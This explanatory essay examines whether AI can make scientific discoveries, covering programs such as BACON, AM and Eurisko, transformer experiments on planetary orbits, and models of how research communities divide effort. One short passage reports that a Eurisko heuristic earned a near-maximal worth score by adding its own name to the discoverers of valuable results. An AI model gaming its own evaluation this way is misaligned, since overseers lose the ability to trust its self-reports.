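Bode's rule misses Mars and Saturn by about 5%, whereas Kepler's law is never off by more than 0.2%. Bode's rule also has three adjustable numbers (0.4, 0.3 and 2), an empty place between Mars and Jupiter, and an exception for Mercury. If Mercury followed the pattern, with *n* at −1, its distance would be 0.55, so users of the rule drop the second term to get 0.4. Kepler's law needs only two small whole-number powers, and its constant is 1 because of the choice of units. The law also holds for Jupiter's moons, with a different constant. Neptune's distance of 30.07 and period of 164.8 years give a constant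 of 1.001.

In 1780, before anyone had found Neptune, a careful astronomer had reason to trust Kepler's law more than Bode's. A program could draw the same distinction if its tolerance, the amount a quantity may vary and still count as constant, were strict enough. With a tolerance of 1%, Kepler's law passes and Bode's fails. But carbon dioxide at ten times atmospheric pressure departs from the ideal gas law by about 5%, so a program with the same tolerance would reject a useful law. It would also have ignored the unexplained part of Mercury's motion. Whoever sets the tolerance needs some idea of which deviations matter, and that varies from one problem to another.

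In most real data sets, finding a formula is easier than judging whether a good fit means anything, because scientists usually consider only a handful of simple relationships between two quantities.

### AM and Eurisko

BACON looks for laws in data that someone supplies, but Douglas Lenat wanted a program that would decide for itself what to study. His 1976 Stanford thesis described AM, which began with about 250 heuristics and 115 basic concepts. Most of the concepts concerned sets and lists, and none of them was the concept of number.

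AM stored each concept as a record with entries for its definition, examples, related concepts and estimated worth. It also kept a list of possible tasks, ranked by the strength of the reasons for doing them. It took the top task, applied any relevant heuristics, and added the resulting concepts and tasks.

AM derived numbers from the idea of equality. Two lists are equal if their first items are equal and the rest of each list is equal too. When AM tried this test on examples, hardly any pairs passed, and one of its heuristics was to try a weaker test when a test almost always fails. Dropping the condition on the first items leaves a test that only compares the lengths of the lists. AM could then represent every list of a given length by a row of identical marks, which is a way of writing a whole number.

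From there AM reached addition and multiplication. Another heuristic is to reverse an interesting operation, and reversing multiplication gives the divisors of a number. A third is to look at extreme cases, such as numbers with very few divisors. Only 1 has a single divisor. The numbers with exactly two are the primes, and those with exactly three are the squares of primes. AM then conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. AM couldn't prove anything, so these were only guesses that fitted its examples.

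AM then continued to produce concepts, but fewer and fewer were interesting. Lenat thought this was because its heuristics were either very general or designed for sets, and it was now working on numbers. He called heuristics "compiled hindsight". They record what would have helped in the past, so they are useful only as far as new problems resemble old ones, and a new domain needs new heuristics.

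This is very close to what Nielsen said 50 years later, and it came from an experiment. But Lenat drew a more hopeful conclusion from it. He thought that if heuristics could produce new mathematical concepts, they should also be able to produce new heuristics.

His next program, Eurisko, stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so that one heuristic could modify another. If a heuristic usually wasted time but had once led to something valuable, Eurisko could try more specialised versions of it. Lenat applied the program to mathematics, chip design and a game in which players design a fleet of warships within a budget. Eurisko's fleet won the game's national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982. One of its heuristics was to choose designs that were almost extreme. By Lenat's account, some of what it had learned in the first year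 still helped in the second.

The wins are weaker evidence than they sound, because Lenat looked through the program's results as it ran and threw out the bad ones. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%. The program also did not rate its own heuristics reliably. One new rule soon had almost the highest possible score for worth, but Lenat found that it only looked for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of their discoverers.

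In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown published a different diagnosis, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. AM changed its concepts by making small edits to short definitions in Lisp, a programming language designed around lists. Lisp is close to the mathematics of sets and lists, so a small random edit often produced another meaningful concept, as with equality and length. Much of AM's success came from this match between the language and the subject. Heuristics require much longer Lisp code, and a small edit to long code usually produces nonsense. Lenat had to split Eurisko's heuristics into many small entries before editing them produced anything useful.

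The same year, Graeme Ritchie and F. K. Hanna argued that Lenat's published account of AM left out too much for anyone to tell what had produced its results. Their complaint makes it harder to choose between the two diagnoses. If Lenat's first diagnosis was right, AM is good evidence for Nielsen, because heuristics that had worked in one domain stopped working in the next. If the second was right, AM's heuristics may never have been as powerful as they seemed, and AM stopped finding useful concepts when these no longer had short definitions in its language. It would then have needed a new language that made the definitions short again. Either way, applying their heuristics for longer did not get Lenat's programs past the point where they got stuck.

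### Who chose the columns

In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter made the best-known objection to BACON. They argued that people had done the hard part before the program started. BACON received only two columns of relevant numbers, and they doubted that Kepler would have taken so many years if somebody had handed him the same numbers.

Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence for Science*, develop this objection using STAHLp, a related program that reconstructs the discovery of oxygen. The program starts with the old theory that mercury consists of calx (now called mercury oxide) and phlogiston, and with Joseph Priestley's observation that calx turns into mercury and a gas. Together, these imply that calx turns into calx, phlogiston and the gas, which makes no sense. The program searches for the smallest repair and arrives at the conclusion that mercury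 combines with the gas to form calx.

But most chemists on the European continent didn't think air could take part in chemical reactions, so they would not have listed the gas. They also didn't routinely measure the air around an experiment. Antoine Lavoisier had to decide to include air, and that the total weight should be the same before and after a reaction. The modellers also selected the two beliefs they gave the program from the many inconsistent ones that chemists held at the time.

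Newer programs receive similar help. AI Feynman, which searches for formulas in physical data, can recover Newton's law of gravity from a table that lists forces alongside the two masses, their positions and the gravitational constant. Newton had to work out that these were the quantities that mattered.

Battleday and Gershman call solving a well-posed problem the easy problem of science, however much work it takes, and they call posing the problem the hard problem. They think the hard problem comes up constantly, not only in scientific revolutions but even when a first-year graduate student chooses a topic.

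Simon's group accepted that BACON covers only one stage of discovery. In their 1987 book *Scientific Discovery*, they suggested that other programs might search for problems, instruments and representations. In 1988 Deepak Kulkarni and Simon published KEKADA, which chooses experiments. They modelled it on Hans Krebs's discovery of how the liver makes urea. When the chemical ornithine has an unexpectedly strong effect, the program investigates that effect next.

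Simon's side could add that Kepler also took his columns from earlier work, since astronomers had long known the planets' periods and Copernicus had worked out their relative distances. This is true, but it helps the critics at least as much. Ptolemy's system left the relative sizes of the orbits open, so astronomers had no column of distances until Copernicus's theory provided one. BACON couldn't have found Kepler's third law from a table that a follower of Ptolemy would have recognised.

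The objection therefore holds for these programs. It is weaker as a claim about all machines, because it doesn't show that choosing a representation can't be done by search, and BACON.4 did add a simple property of its own. Battleday and Gershman wrote in 2024 that even the modest reformulations a graduate student makes were beyond AI. By 2026, Jedlička argues, people working with the most autonomous research systems may only have to set the objective, write the prompt and supervise, though setting the objective still includes deciding what is worth pursuing.

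### A network trained on orbits

Kepler's third law summarises data, while Newton's law of gravity explains why the summary is true. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that becomes very good at summarising data also learns to explain it.

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict where the planets would be next. On systems it hadn't seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

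Then they trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system and asked for the rest. Someone who understood Newton's law could work out the others, but the network's answers were poor. The researchers also trained it on 10,000 systems and used symbolic regression, a modern and much more powerful relative of BACON, to find a formula that matched its answers. Newton's law says that

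*F* ∝ *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*²

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. For one sample of systems, the best match to the network was

*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*<sub>1</sub>))

which doesn't depend on distance at all. Four other samples gave four other formulas, none of them sensible. A simpler learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the right law every time.

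An orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, which the formula requires, so the network may have lacked the information it needed. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by repeating the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and with a test that made the masses easier to infer, but the formula was still wrong. They also found that a network that nearly always predicted legal moves in the board game Othello often got the board position wrong, but close enough that the legal moves were the same. These networks seem to have learned little beyond what they needed for prediction.

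That description would also fit Kepler, who had the ellipses but not the law of gravity. Newton's *Principia* came 78 years after Kepler's first two laws. The experiment shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a deeper theory. It doesn't rule out that some network could find one, and a follow-up found reasons to think the design was at fault.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the first network divided space into 7,000 bins in each direction and treated each bin as a separate symbol. It had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it did so badly. Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then looked for physical quantities in its internal activity.

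When the network was given the last 100 positions, the researchers could read off the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. When it was given only the last two, the reverse was true. The first network worked like Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, and the second like Newton, who explained them by a force.

The reason is fairly simple. If no force acted, a planet would repeat its last step exactly. So over a short time Δ*t*,

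next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δ*t*)² × acceleration

A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, because that is the only quantity missing from the formula. In these simulations the Sun's mass never changed, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position.

Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that a general-purpose network can discover Newtonian mechanics if it has a few simple assumptions built in. But they knew that two positions were enough because they already knew Newton's laws. As they acknowledge, they also had to know which quantities to look for inside the network, and the network did not produce an equation. The objection to BACON therefore applies here too, though less strongly, since "the future depends on the recent past" is a much more general hint than a column of distances.

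The follow-up also found that the network with the longer view made better predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. A developer choosing between the two networks by accuracy alone would have picked the Keplerian one. This supports Patel's worry about training models on quick checks, at least where the check is accuracy on familiar orbits. The advantage of Newton's theory shows on new problems, such as tides and comets, so a test would have to include some of those to reward it.

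### Whether AI can replace a framework

Some researchers conclude from results like these that AI can predict within an existing framework but not replace it. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* summarises a version of this argument by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. He accepts that language models can find patterns, carry out deductions and choose the best of several known explanations, and that they could probably even derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. But he argues that they can't invent an explanation unlike anything in their training text.

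Zahavy gives two reasons. The first is that models learn from errors, and Einstein had hardly any to learn from, because Newton's theory worked very well and astronomers could explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet. The second is that Einstein reached general relativity by imagining how it would feel to fall freely, which Zahavy thinks requires something like a body, or at least a simulation of one.

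Neither reason is decisive. Mercury's orbit did give Einstein an error to work with, and someone can find the conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity by reading. People had also written about falling for centuries, and it isn't clear why a model would need to have felt it. Zahavy argues more convincingly that training to reduce small errors favours small repairs, just as trying to correct a small error led astronomers to propose Vulcan.

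The direct way to settle this is to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test at a conference in New Delhi. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), the model would learn everything people knew up to 1911 and then have to find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis expects an AI system to pass within ten years. Einstein had already published his idea about falling and gravity, the step Zahavy considers hardest, in 1907. A model trained on text up to 1911 could read about it, so the test is easier than it may seem.

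Several groups have trained models on old texts, though mostly for other purposes. The table shows the models for which *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) gives sizes, along with some of the physics that came too late to be in each model's training texts.

| Model | Parameters | Text up to | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | The Michelson–Morley experiment, the electron |
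| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | Planck's quantum |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | Special relativity |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | General relativity, Heisenberg's quantum mechanics |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | The neutron, nuclear fission |

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released the largest such model in April (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Its training text is too recent for a test on relativity or the founding of quantum mechanics. The model is also small by today's standards. Its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion.

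Old text is scarce and hard to use. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that when the developers used standard software to convert scanned pages to text, the model learned only 30% as well as from human transcriptions. Later knowledge also gets into the training text through new prefaces, footnotes and wrong dates in library catalogues. Despite a filter, the model, called talkie, had picked up facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the Second World War. The developers then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers while training it to follow instructions, which is another way for modern ideas to enter.

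A more direct test has produced little so far. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) trained a model with 110 million parameters on general text and then on astronomy that put the Earth at the centre, to see whether it would arrive at the idea that the Earth moves. The model sometimes produced phrases that came close, but less often after the astronomy training than before. Even statements that put the Earth at the centre made up only 1.9% of its output, so the model could hardly state the old theory, and we can't learn much from its failure to replace it.

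Failure would be more informative if the model could first solve ordinary problems of its period, such as those in a physics examination from 1900, because researchers would then know that it knew the physics and lacked the new idea. Success would refute the claim that AI can't replace a framework, but only if the researchers hadn't helped the model. The computer scientist Pavel Panchekha doubts that scientists of the time could have written any prompt that would lead a model to evolution or special relativity. Someone who writes one today already knows what to ask about. Researchers would also be using hindsight if they generated 10,000 answers and picked the one that most resembled Einstein's.

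Judging a model's answers is also difficult. If a model trained on text up to 1900 produced something like Lorentz's completed theory, most people would probably mark it wrong, although no experiment could have distinguished that theory from Einstein's.

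## How a research community gains when its members try different ideas

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Nielsen proposed that when a field's methods stop working, many people should try different ideas. It isn't obvious that this is a good use of people, because if one idea is more likely to succeed than the others, everyone who works on something else seems to be making a worse choice.

Kuhn argued in a 1977 essay that science needs reasonable people to disagree. A new theory usually has little evidence behind it at first, so somebody has to develop it for years before everyone else will accept it. If all scientists chose between theories by the same rule, they would all make the same choice at the same time, and nobody would do that early work. Philosophers have since built models to work out when disagreement helps, while economists and sociologists have looked for its effects in real research.

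### Splitting twenty researchers between two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, treated the problem as one of allocating people. He imagined chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study it with X-rays, or they can guess and build models. Each method has a maximum chance of success. In the simplest version, each extra researcher moves the chance closer to that maximum, but by less than the one before.

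Suppose that *n* researchers using method A succeed with probability

0.6 (1 − *e*<sup>−0.2*n*</sup>)

and that for method B the 0.6 becomes 0.4. A is the better method for any number of people. But if all 20 researchers in the field use A, their chance of success is 0.59, very close to the ceiling of 0.6. The twentieth person adds only about a quarter of a percentage point. Working on B instead, the same person would add about 3 points, if the two methods succeed or fail independently.

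How much the community gains by splitting depends on how the two outcomes are related. The table shows the chance that at least one method succeeds.

| Researchers on A and B | Outcomes independent | At most one method can succeed | B succeeds only if A does, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 15 and 5 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 12 and 8 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

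Kitcher assumed, to keep the algebra short, that at most one method can succeed. If *N* is the number of researchers, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the ceilings, and *k* is how quickly the methods respond to extra people (0.2 here), the best number to put on A is

(*kN* + ln *p*<sub>1</sub> − ln *p*<sub>2</sub>) / 2*k*

This comes to 11 out of 20, even though A is half as good again as B.

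The last column describes two approaches that rest on the same assumption and so tend to fail together. Splitting researchers between them makes things worse. Physicists around 1900 had many theories of the ether, and they could have added more without getting any closer to special relativity. The number of ideas in a field is therefore a poor guide to its chances unless the ideas can fail for different reasons, and the same is true of AI systems trained on much the same text.

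### Why people crowd together, and what credit changes

A chemist working alone would have an 11% chance of success with method A and a 7% chance with method B, so if she asks only which method is better, she will choose A. If her 19 colleagues reason the same way, all 20 will work on A. Each choice is sensible, but the group's chance of success is ten percentage points lower than it could have been if some had chosen B.

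Kitcher then supposed that the chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. With all 20 on A, each has about a 3% chance of winning, but the first to switch to B would have a 7% chance, so somebody switches. In this example, people stop switching when 13 are on A and 7 on B, which gives the community a 0.69 chance of success, close to the maximum. Scientists who want a prize can therefore divide themselves between methods better than scientists who care only about finding the truth. This calculation of who switches, like Kitcher's, ignores the possibility that both methods succeed, but allowing for it makes little difference.

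By custom, the first scientist to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, and someone who makes it a month later gets very little. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defended this custom as a way of allocating effort among research programmes. Society gains little from learning the same thing twice, so it has little reason to reward the second discoverer. The custom also gives scientists a reason to avoid approaches that many others are already pursuing.

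The argument works best where people can quickly tell whether an answer is right. Kitcher assumed they can, which is reasonable for a molecule's structure but would not have been for Copernicus's theory in 1543. If the first answer may be wrong, working it out a second time is valuable after all. *Novelty versus Replicability* (Romero, 2017) argues that the priority rule systematically discourages scientists from repeating each other's work, and that Kitcher and Strevens assumed findings would hold up. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2020) adds that the rule's effects depend on how news of a discovery spreads, so it may not reward people as fairly as its defenders suppose.

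Prizes can also fail to spread people out when an approach needs a critical mass. Suppose each method needs ten people to reach its ceiling *p*, and that its chance of success follows another of Kitcher's curves,

*p* (3*x*² − 2*x*³)

where *x* is the number of people on it divided by ten. With everyone on A, each researcher still has a 3% chance of the prize. Someone who leaves for B alone has a chance of only about 1%, so nobody leaves. But if five people move together, they have a 20% chance between them, or 4% each. Kitcher concluded that a laboratory director who can take a whole group along may make a community more flexible, even though it gives the group's members less freedom to choose.

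### When a good idea has bad luck

In Kitcher's model, researchers know the odds. Real researchers usually have to learn them from results, which can be misleading. Zollman (2007) studied this problem with a model devised by two economists. Doctors have an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that works either slightly more often or slightly less. In each round, a doctor gives whichever treatment she thinks is better to 1,000 patients. She then revises her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. Only doctors who use the new treatment produce evidence about it, so if they all give it up when it is in fact better, they can never find out.

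In Zollman's simulations the new treatment works 50.1% of the time, so about 46% of batches of 1,000 patients will count against it by chance. If every doctor sees every result, an unlucky start can turn all of them against the better treatment. If the doctors form a ring in which each hears only from two neighbours, a few are likely to miss the early bad results and keep using the new treatment. Their later results can lead the others to return to it. Zollman found that the ring reached the right answer more often, but the fully connected group reached an answer sooner.

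This result has attracted a lot of attention because it seems to imply that scientists should know less about each other's work. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tested how far it holds with at least 10,000 simulations for each of many settings. With ten doctors and a new treatment that works 51% of the time, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points. At 52.5% the advantage disappeared, because only about one batch in twenty is misleading. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original 50.1%, the ring was right every time and the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

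So poor communication helps only when the problem is hard because the rival treatments are nearly equal, the community is small, or the data come in small batches. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think it would be better for some doctors to keep testing the treatment that looks worse, or for everyone to demand more data before deciding. In a later version of the model, Zollman found that strong initial opinions protect an idea much as poor communication does. But when doctors had both, they often failed to agree at all. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, likewise warn that whatever keeps scientists' views varied can also delay agreement on a theory that is already well supported.

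### The disputed case of stomach ulcers

Zollman illustrated the danger in 2010 with the history of stomach ulcers. Some doctors had suspected since the nineteenth century that bacteria caused them. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and reported no bacteria in their stomach linings, but he used a stain that doesn't show the relevant kind well. On the usual account, his study led doctors to abandon the bacterial theory for about 30 years, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the main cause of ulcers.

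Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked this account by searching 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid. Doctors had therefore largely dropped the bacterial theory before Palmer's study appeared. They had other reasons to doubt it. Earlier in the century, researchers had blamed several bacteria, but others had failed to reproduce the results. Surgeons could reduce stomach acid by cutting a nerve, and many patients improved. During the Second World War, doctors also came to associate ulcers with stress. The sample leaves out papers in other languages and papers that the database had labelled differently, but it would have to be very unrepresentative for the usual account to be right.

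Medicine did have too little variety in its ideas about ulcers for several decades, but too much communication doesn't seem to have been the cause. If anything, one part of the story suggests there was too little. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success. He couldn't get his results published, the authorities eventually fined him, and most of the medical community never heard how his treatment had turned out.

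Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a better example. When misleading results spread widely, more people can also notice what is wrong with them. This usually leads to a controversy in which both sides carry on.

### Followers and mavericks

Sometimes many approaches to a topic lead to something worth knowing. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models such a topic as a grid of 101 by 101 squares, each representing one approach. The height of a square is the importance of what a scientist would learn there, and the grid is flat except for two hills. Scientists start on the flat part and can see only the squares next to them and those they have visited. Followers go where others have been, mavericks avoid those squares, and a control group ignores everyone else.

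Ten mavericks found both summits in 99% of runs, after 80 rounds on average, while ten followers never did. A group of 400 followers explored only 17% of the two hills, but 28% when ten mavericks were added. Weisberg and Muldoon thought the mavericks were leading followers to better ground. Since being a maverick probably takes more resources, they recommended a community of many followers and a few mavericks.

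Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, examined the code and found that programming errors caused much of this. One line used "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than", so a lone follower on flat ground moved back and forth between two squares forever. Another error kept the control group standing still on flat ground 98% of the time. In the corrected program, ten controls found both summits in every run, ten followers did so in 79% of runs, and ten mavericks did so in 75%. Adding mavericks no longer helped the followers, and the total explored rose only by what the mavericks explored themselves.

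Variety may still help, despite the corrected model's results. *The epistemic division of labor revisited* (Thoma, 2015) presents another landscape model, in which a mixture of explorers and followers does better as long as scientists can move to fairly distant topics and know something about work unlike their own. But *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) shows that small changes to the rules simulated scientists follow can change the results considerably. Nobody has measured which rules real scientists follow, or what the landscape of a real topic looks like, so these models are a weak basis for advice on how many mavericks to fund.

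### Diversity and ability

The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page made a bolder claim in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). Alexander and colleagues point out that the problem solvers in Hong and Page's model differ in how they represent a problem as well as in how they search.

In Hong and Page's simulation, 2,000 points form a circle, and each has a random value between 0 and 100. A problem solver has three different step sizes between 1 and 12, such as 2, 7 and 11. It tries each in turn, moves whenever a step leads to a higher value, and stops when none does. There are 1,320 possible solvers, counting different orders of the same steps separately. In a group, each member starts from the point where the previous one stopped. Working as a group, the ten solvers that did best on their own reached an average value of 92.6, while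 ten chosen at random reached 94.5. The best solvers tended to have similar step sizes, so they got stuck at the same points.

Hong and Page also proved that a large enough random group of solvers does better than a group of the same size made up of the best solvers from a very large pool. The pool is drawn at random, with repeats allowed. They assumed that no solver always finds the best point, and that at every other point at least one solver can improve on the current value.

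The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem has almost no content. A large enough pool contains many copies of the single best solver, so the "high-ability" group consists entirely of these copies, which all get stuck in the same places. A large enough random group contains every type of solver, so by assumption someone in it can always make the next improvement. The theorem therefore compares a varied group with a group of identical solvers, and it doesn't show whether ten varied beginners would beat ten experts who differ somewhat from each other.

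Her criticism shows that the theorem is not evidence about real groups, but it doesn't apply to the simulation, where the ten best solvers were all different. Patrick Grim and colleagues addressed the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). The values on Hong and Page's circle are random, so a solver that does well on one circle has little advantage on the next. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points more alike, ability carried over from one problem to another, and groups of the best performers could beat random groups.

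When past success predicts future success, a field should rely on the people and methods with the best records. A variety of people and methods has the advantage when success on old problems is little help with a new one, which fits Nielsen's description of where science gets stuck.

### What happens in real research

Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested whether prominent scientists hold back other approaches. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), they identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared their subfields with similar ones whose leading scientist lived. After an eminent scientist died, their former collaborators published much less in the subfield, while researchers who had never worked with that scientist published about 8% more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers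 were unusually likely to become highly cited.

Few of the stars could have blocked rivals through journals or grant committees. Outsiders seem to have stayed away mainly because they were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Since a death usually has nothing to do with the state of the subfield, the comparison is good evidence that the star's presence kept some people out. It doesn't show that the subfield would have been better off without the star, who may have done much to create it.

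The size of research teams may matter too, because a community of a given size can try more things at once if it works in small groups. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019). They scored how far each work had made its sources obsolete, using the measure that has fallen in every field of science since 1945:

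(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

where *a* is the number of later works that cite it without citing its sources, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only the sources. As teams grew from one member to 50, papers fell by 70 percentile points on this measure, software by 50 and patents by 30. The same people also tended to score lower when they worked in larger teams.

But Alexander Petersen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that longer reference lists lower the score regardless of how original a paper is. When they corrected for this, the effect of team size was small, and it reversed for teams of eight or more. Small teams probably do more of the exploring in some fields, but the original figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear.

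In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2015), Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans studied how often scientists take risks. They used the abstracts of 6.4 million papers in biomedicine and chemistry to build a network of chemicals, linking those that appeared in the same abstract. More than 60% of the papers added no new chemical or link. Papers that added something new were more likely to become highly cited, but not by enough to make up for the greater risk of having nothing to publish. Winners of major prizes had taken such risks more often.

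Kitcher's model leaves out that risk. His chemists compare their chances of winning a prize, and none of them has more than a few per cent chance. A scientist who must publish steadily to keep a job can't rely on such odds, and will reasonably prefer a crowded topic that is sure to yield results. So credit for priority may spread people among the approaches to a famous problem but still leave too few working on ideas that might fail.

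In a companion study, Rzhetsky and colleagues simulated thousands of other ways of exploring the same kind of network. Scientists' cautious strategy was efficient while the network was new, but once it matured, riskier strategies found new links much faster. Publishing failed experiments also made discovery much faster, because it saves others from repeating them.

### When concentrated effort does better

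When some members try unlikely ideas, fewer are left to work on the likely one. In the worked example, Kitcher's formula implies that a community of only two or three people should put everyone on method A, and should assign one person to B only once it has four.

The threshold is higher for approaches that need many people or expensive equipment. Suppose each method in the critical-mass example needs 20 people instead of ten to reach its ceiling, and the field has only 20. An even split then gives at most a 0.5 chance of success, while putting everyone on A gives 0.6. A country that can afford only one large particle accelerator is in roughly this position. Concentrating on one method also makes sense when it is known to work and the main obstacle is the amount of labour, as it was for much of the work on protein structures behind AlphaFold.

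For rival theories, the choice depends on how strongly the evidence favours one of them. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the probability that the favourite is true and *q*<sub>2</sub> the probability that its rival is, with the two adding up to 1. If everyone works on the favourite, the community gains *u*<sub>1</sub> if it is true and loses the same amount if it is false. If people work on both, the community gains a smaller amount, *u*<sub>2</sub>, provided that the true theory overcomes its current difficulties, which happens with probability *p*. Otherwise it gains nothing. Kitcher showed that splitting is better when

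*p* *u*<sub>2</sub> > (*q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>2</sub>) *u*<sub>1</sub>

If *p* is one half and *u*<sub>2</sub> is half of *u*<sub>1</sub>, the community should split as long as the favourite's probability is below 62.5%. Above that, everyone should work on the favourite.

The formula's weakness is that it takes the probabilities as given. After the discovery of Neptune, an astronomer might reasonably have thought it 90% likely that an unseen planet was disturbing Mercury, and under the formula everyone would then have looked for Vulcan. Geologists in the 1920s and 1930s had an even better reason to reject Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move, because apparently rigorous calculations showed that this would require impossibly large forces. A few of them, most notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing the theory anyway. By the end of the 1960s most geologists had accepted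 that continents move.

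## Whether many AI systems produce many different ideas

Few of du Toit's colleagues would have wanted to risk their careers on continental drift. An AI model has no career to lose, and its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow. In principle, a field could assign a team of copies to every unpopular theory. Depending on how much the copies' ideas differ, a million of them might achieve as much as a million researchers, or only as much as one researcher with a lot of time.

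### Correlated and independent tries

Copies of a model have the same parameters. Their answers differ partly because people give them different instructions and material, and partly by chance. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities.

Suppose a single try at a problem has a 0.1% chance of success. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

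1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>

If each try has a 0.1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 63%. If the tries are perfectly correlated, they all succeed or all fail, so the chance is still 0.1%.

Copies of a real model probably fall somewhere in between. If a model's training lets it solve only one in 100 of a field's hardest problems, and each try at a problem it can solve has a 10% chance of success, then a single try still succeeds 0.1% of the time, averaged over all the problems. A thousand tries will almost certainly solve any problem the model can solve but none of the other 99, so the overall chance is 1%, and even a million tries wouldn't raise it. A hundred different models with ten tries each would do far better, provided that the problems one model could solve were unrelated to those another could.

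| How the 1,000 tries are related | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Perfectly correlated | 0.1% |
| One model that can solve 1 problem in 100 | 1% |
| 100 such models with unrelated strengths, ten tries each | 48% |
| Independent | 63% |

Correlation matters much less when a field has a working method and is only short of labour. Large teams of agents can also be worth running on famous problems. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) notes that OpenAI used as many as 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

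Most of the evidence is about how similar AI-generated ideas look. That similarity is only a rough guide to whether the ideas would all fail together, as the many theories of the ether did.

### Research ideas from one model

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics. All the topics were about better ways to prompt language models, for example to make them more accurate or less biased. Each prompt included randomly selected related papers, the titles of earlier ideas, and an instruction not to repeat those ideas.

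To find duplicates, they turned each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. An idea counted as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on a topic, or 5%, were not duplicates. New ideas became rarer as the model generated more, and the number of distinct ideas eventually levelled off.

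If each distinct idea had a 0.1% chance of success and duplicates added nothing, 200 distinct ideas would give an 18% chance that at least one succeeds, and 4,000 would give a 98% chance.

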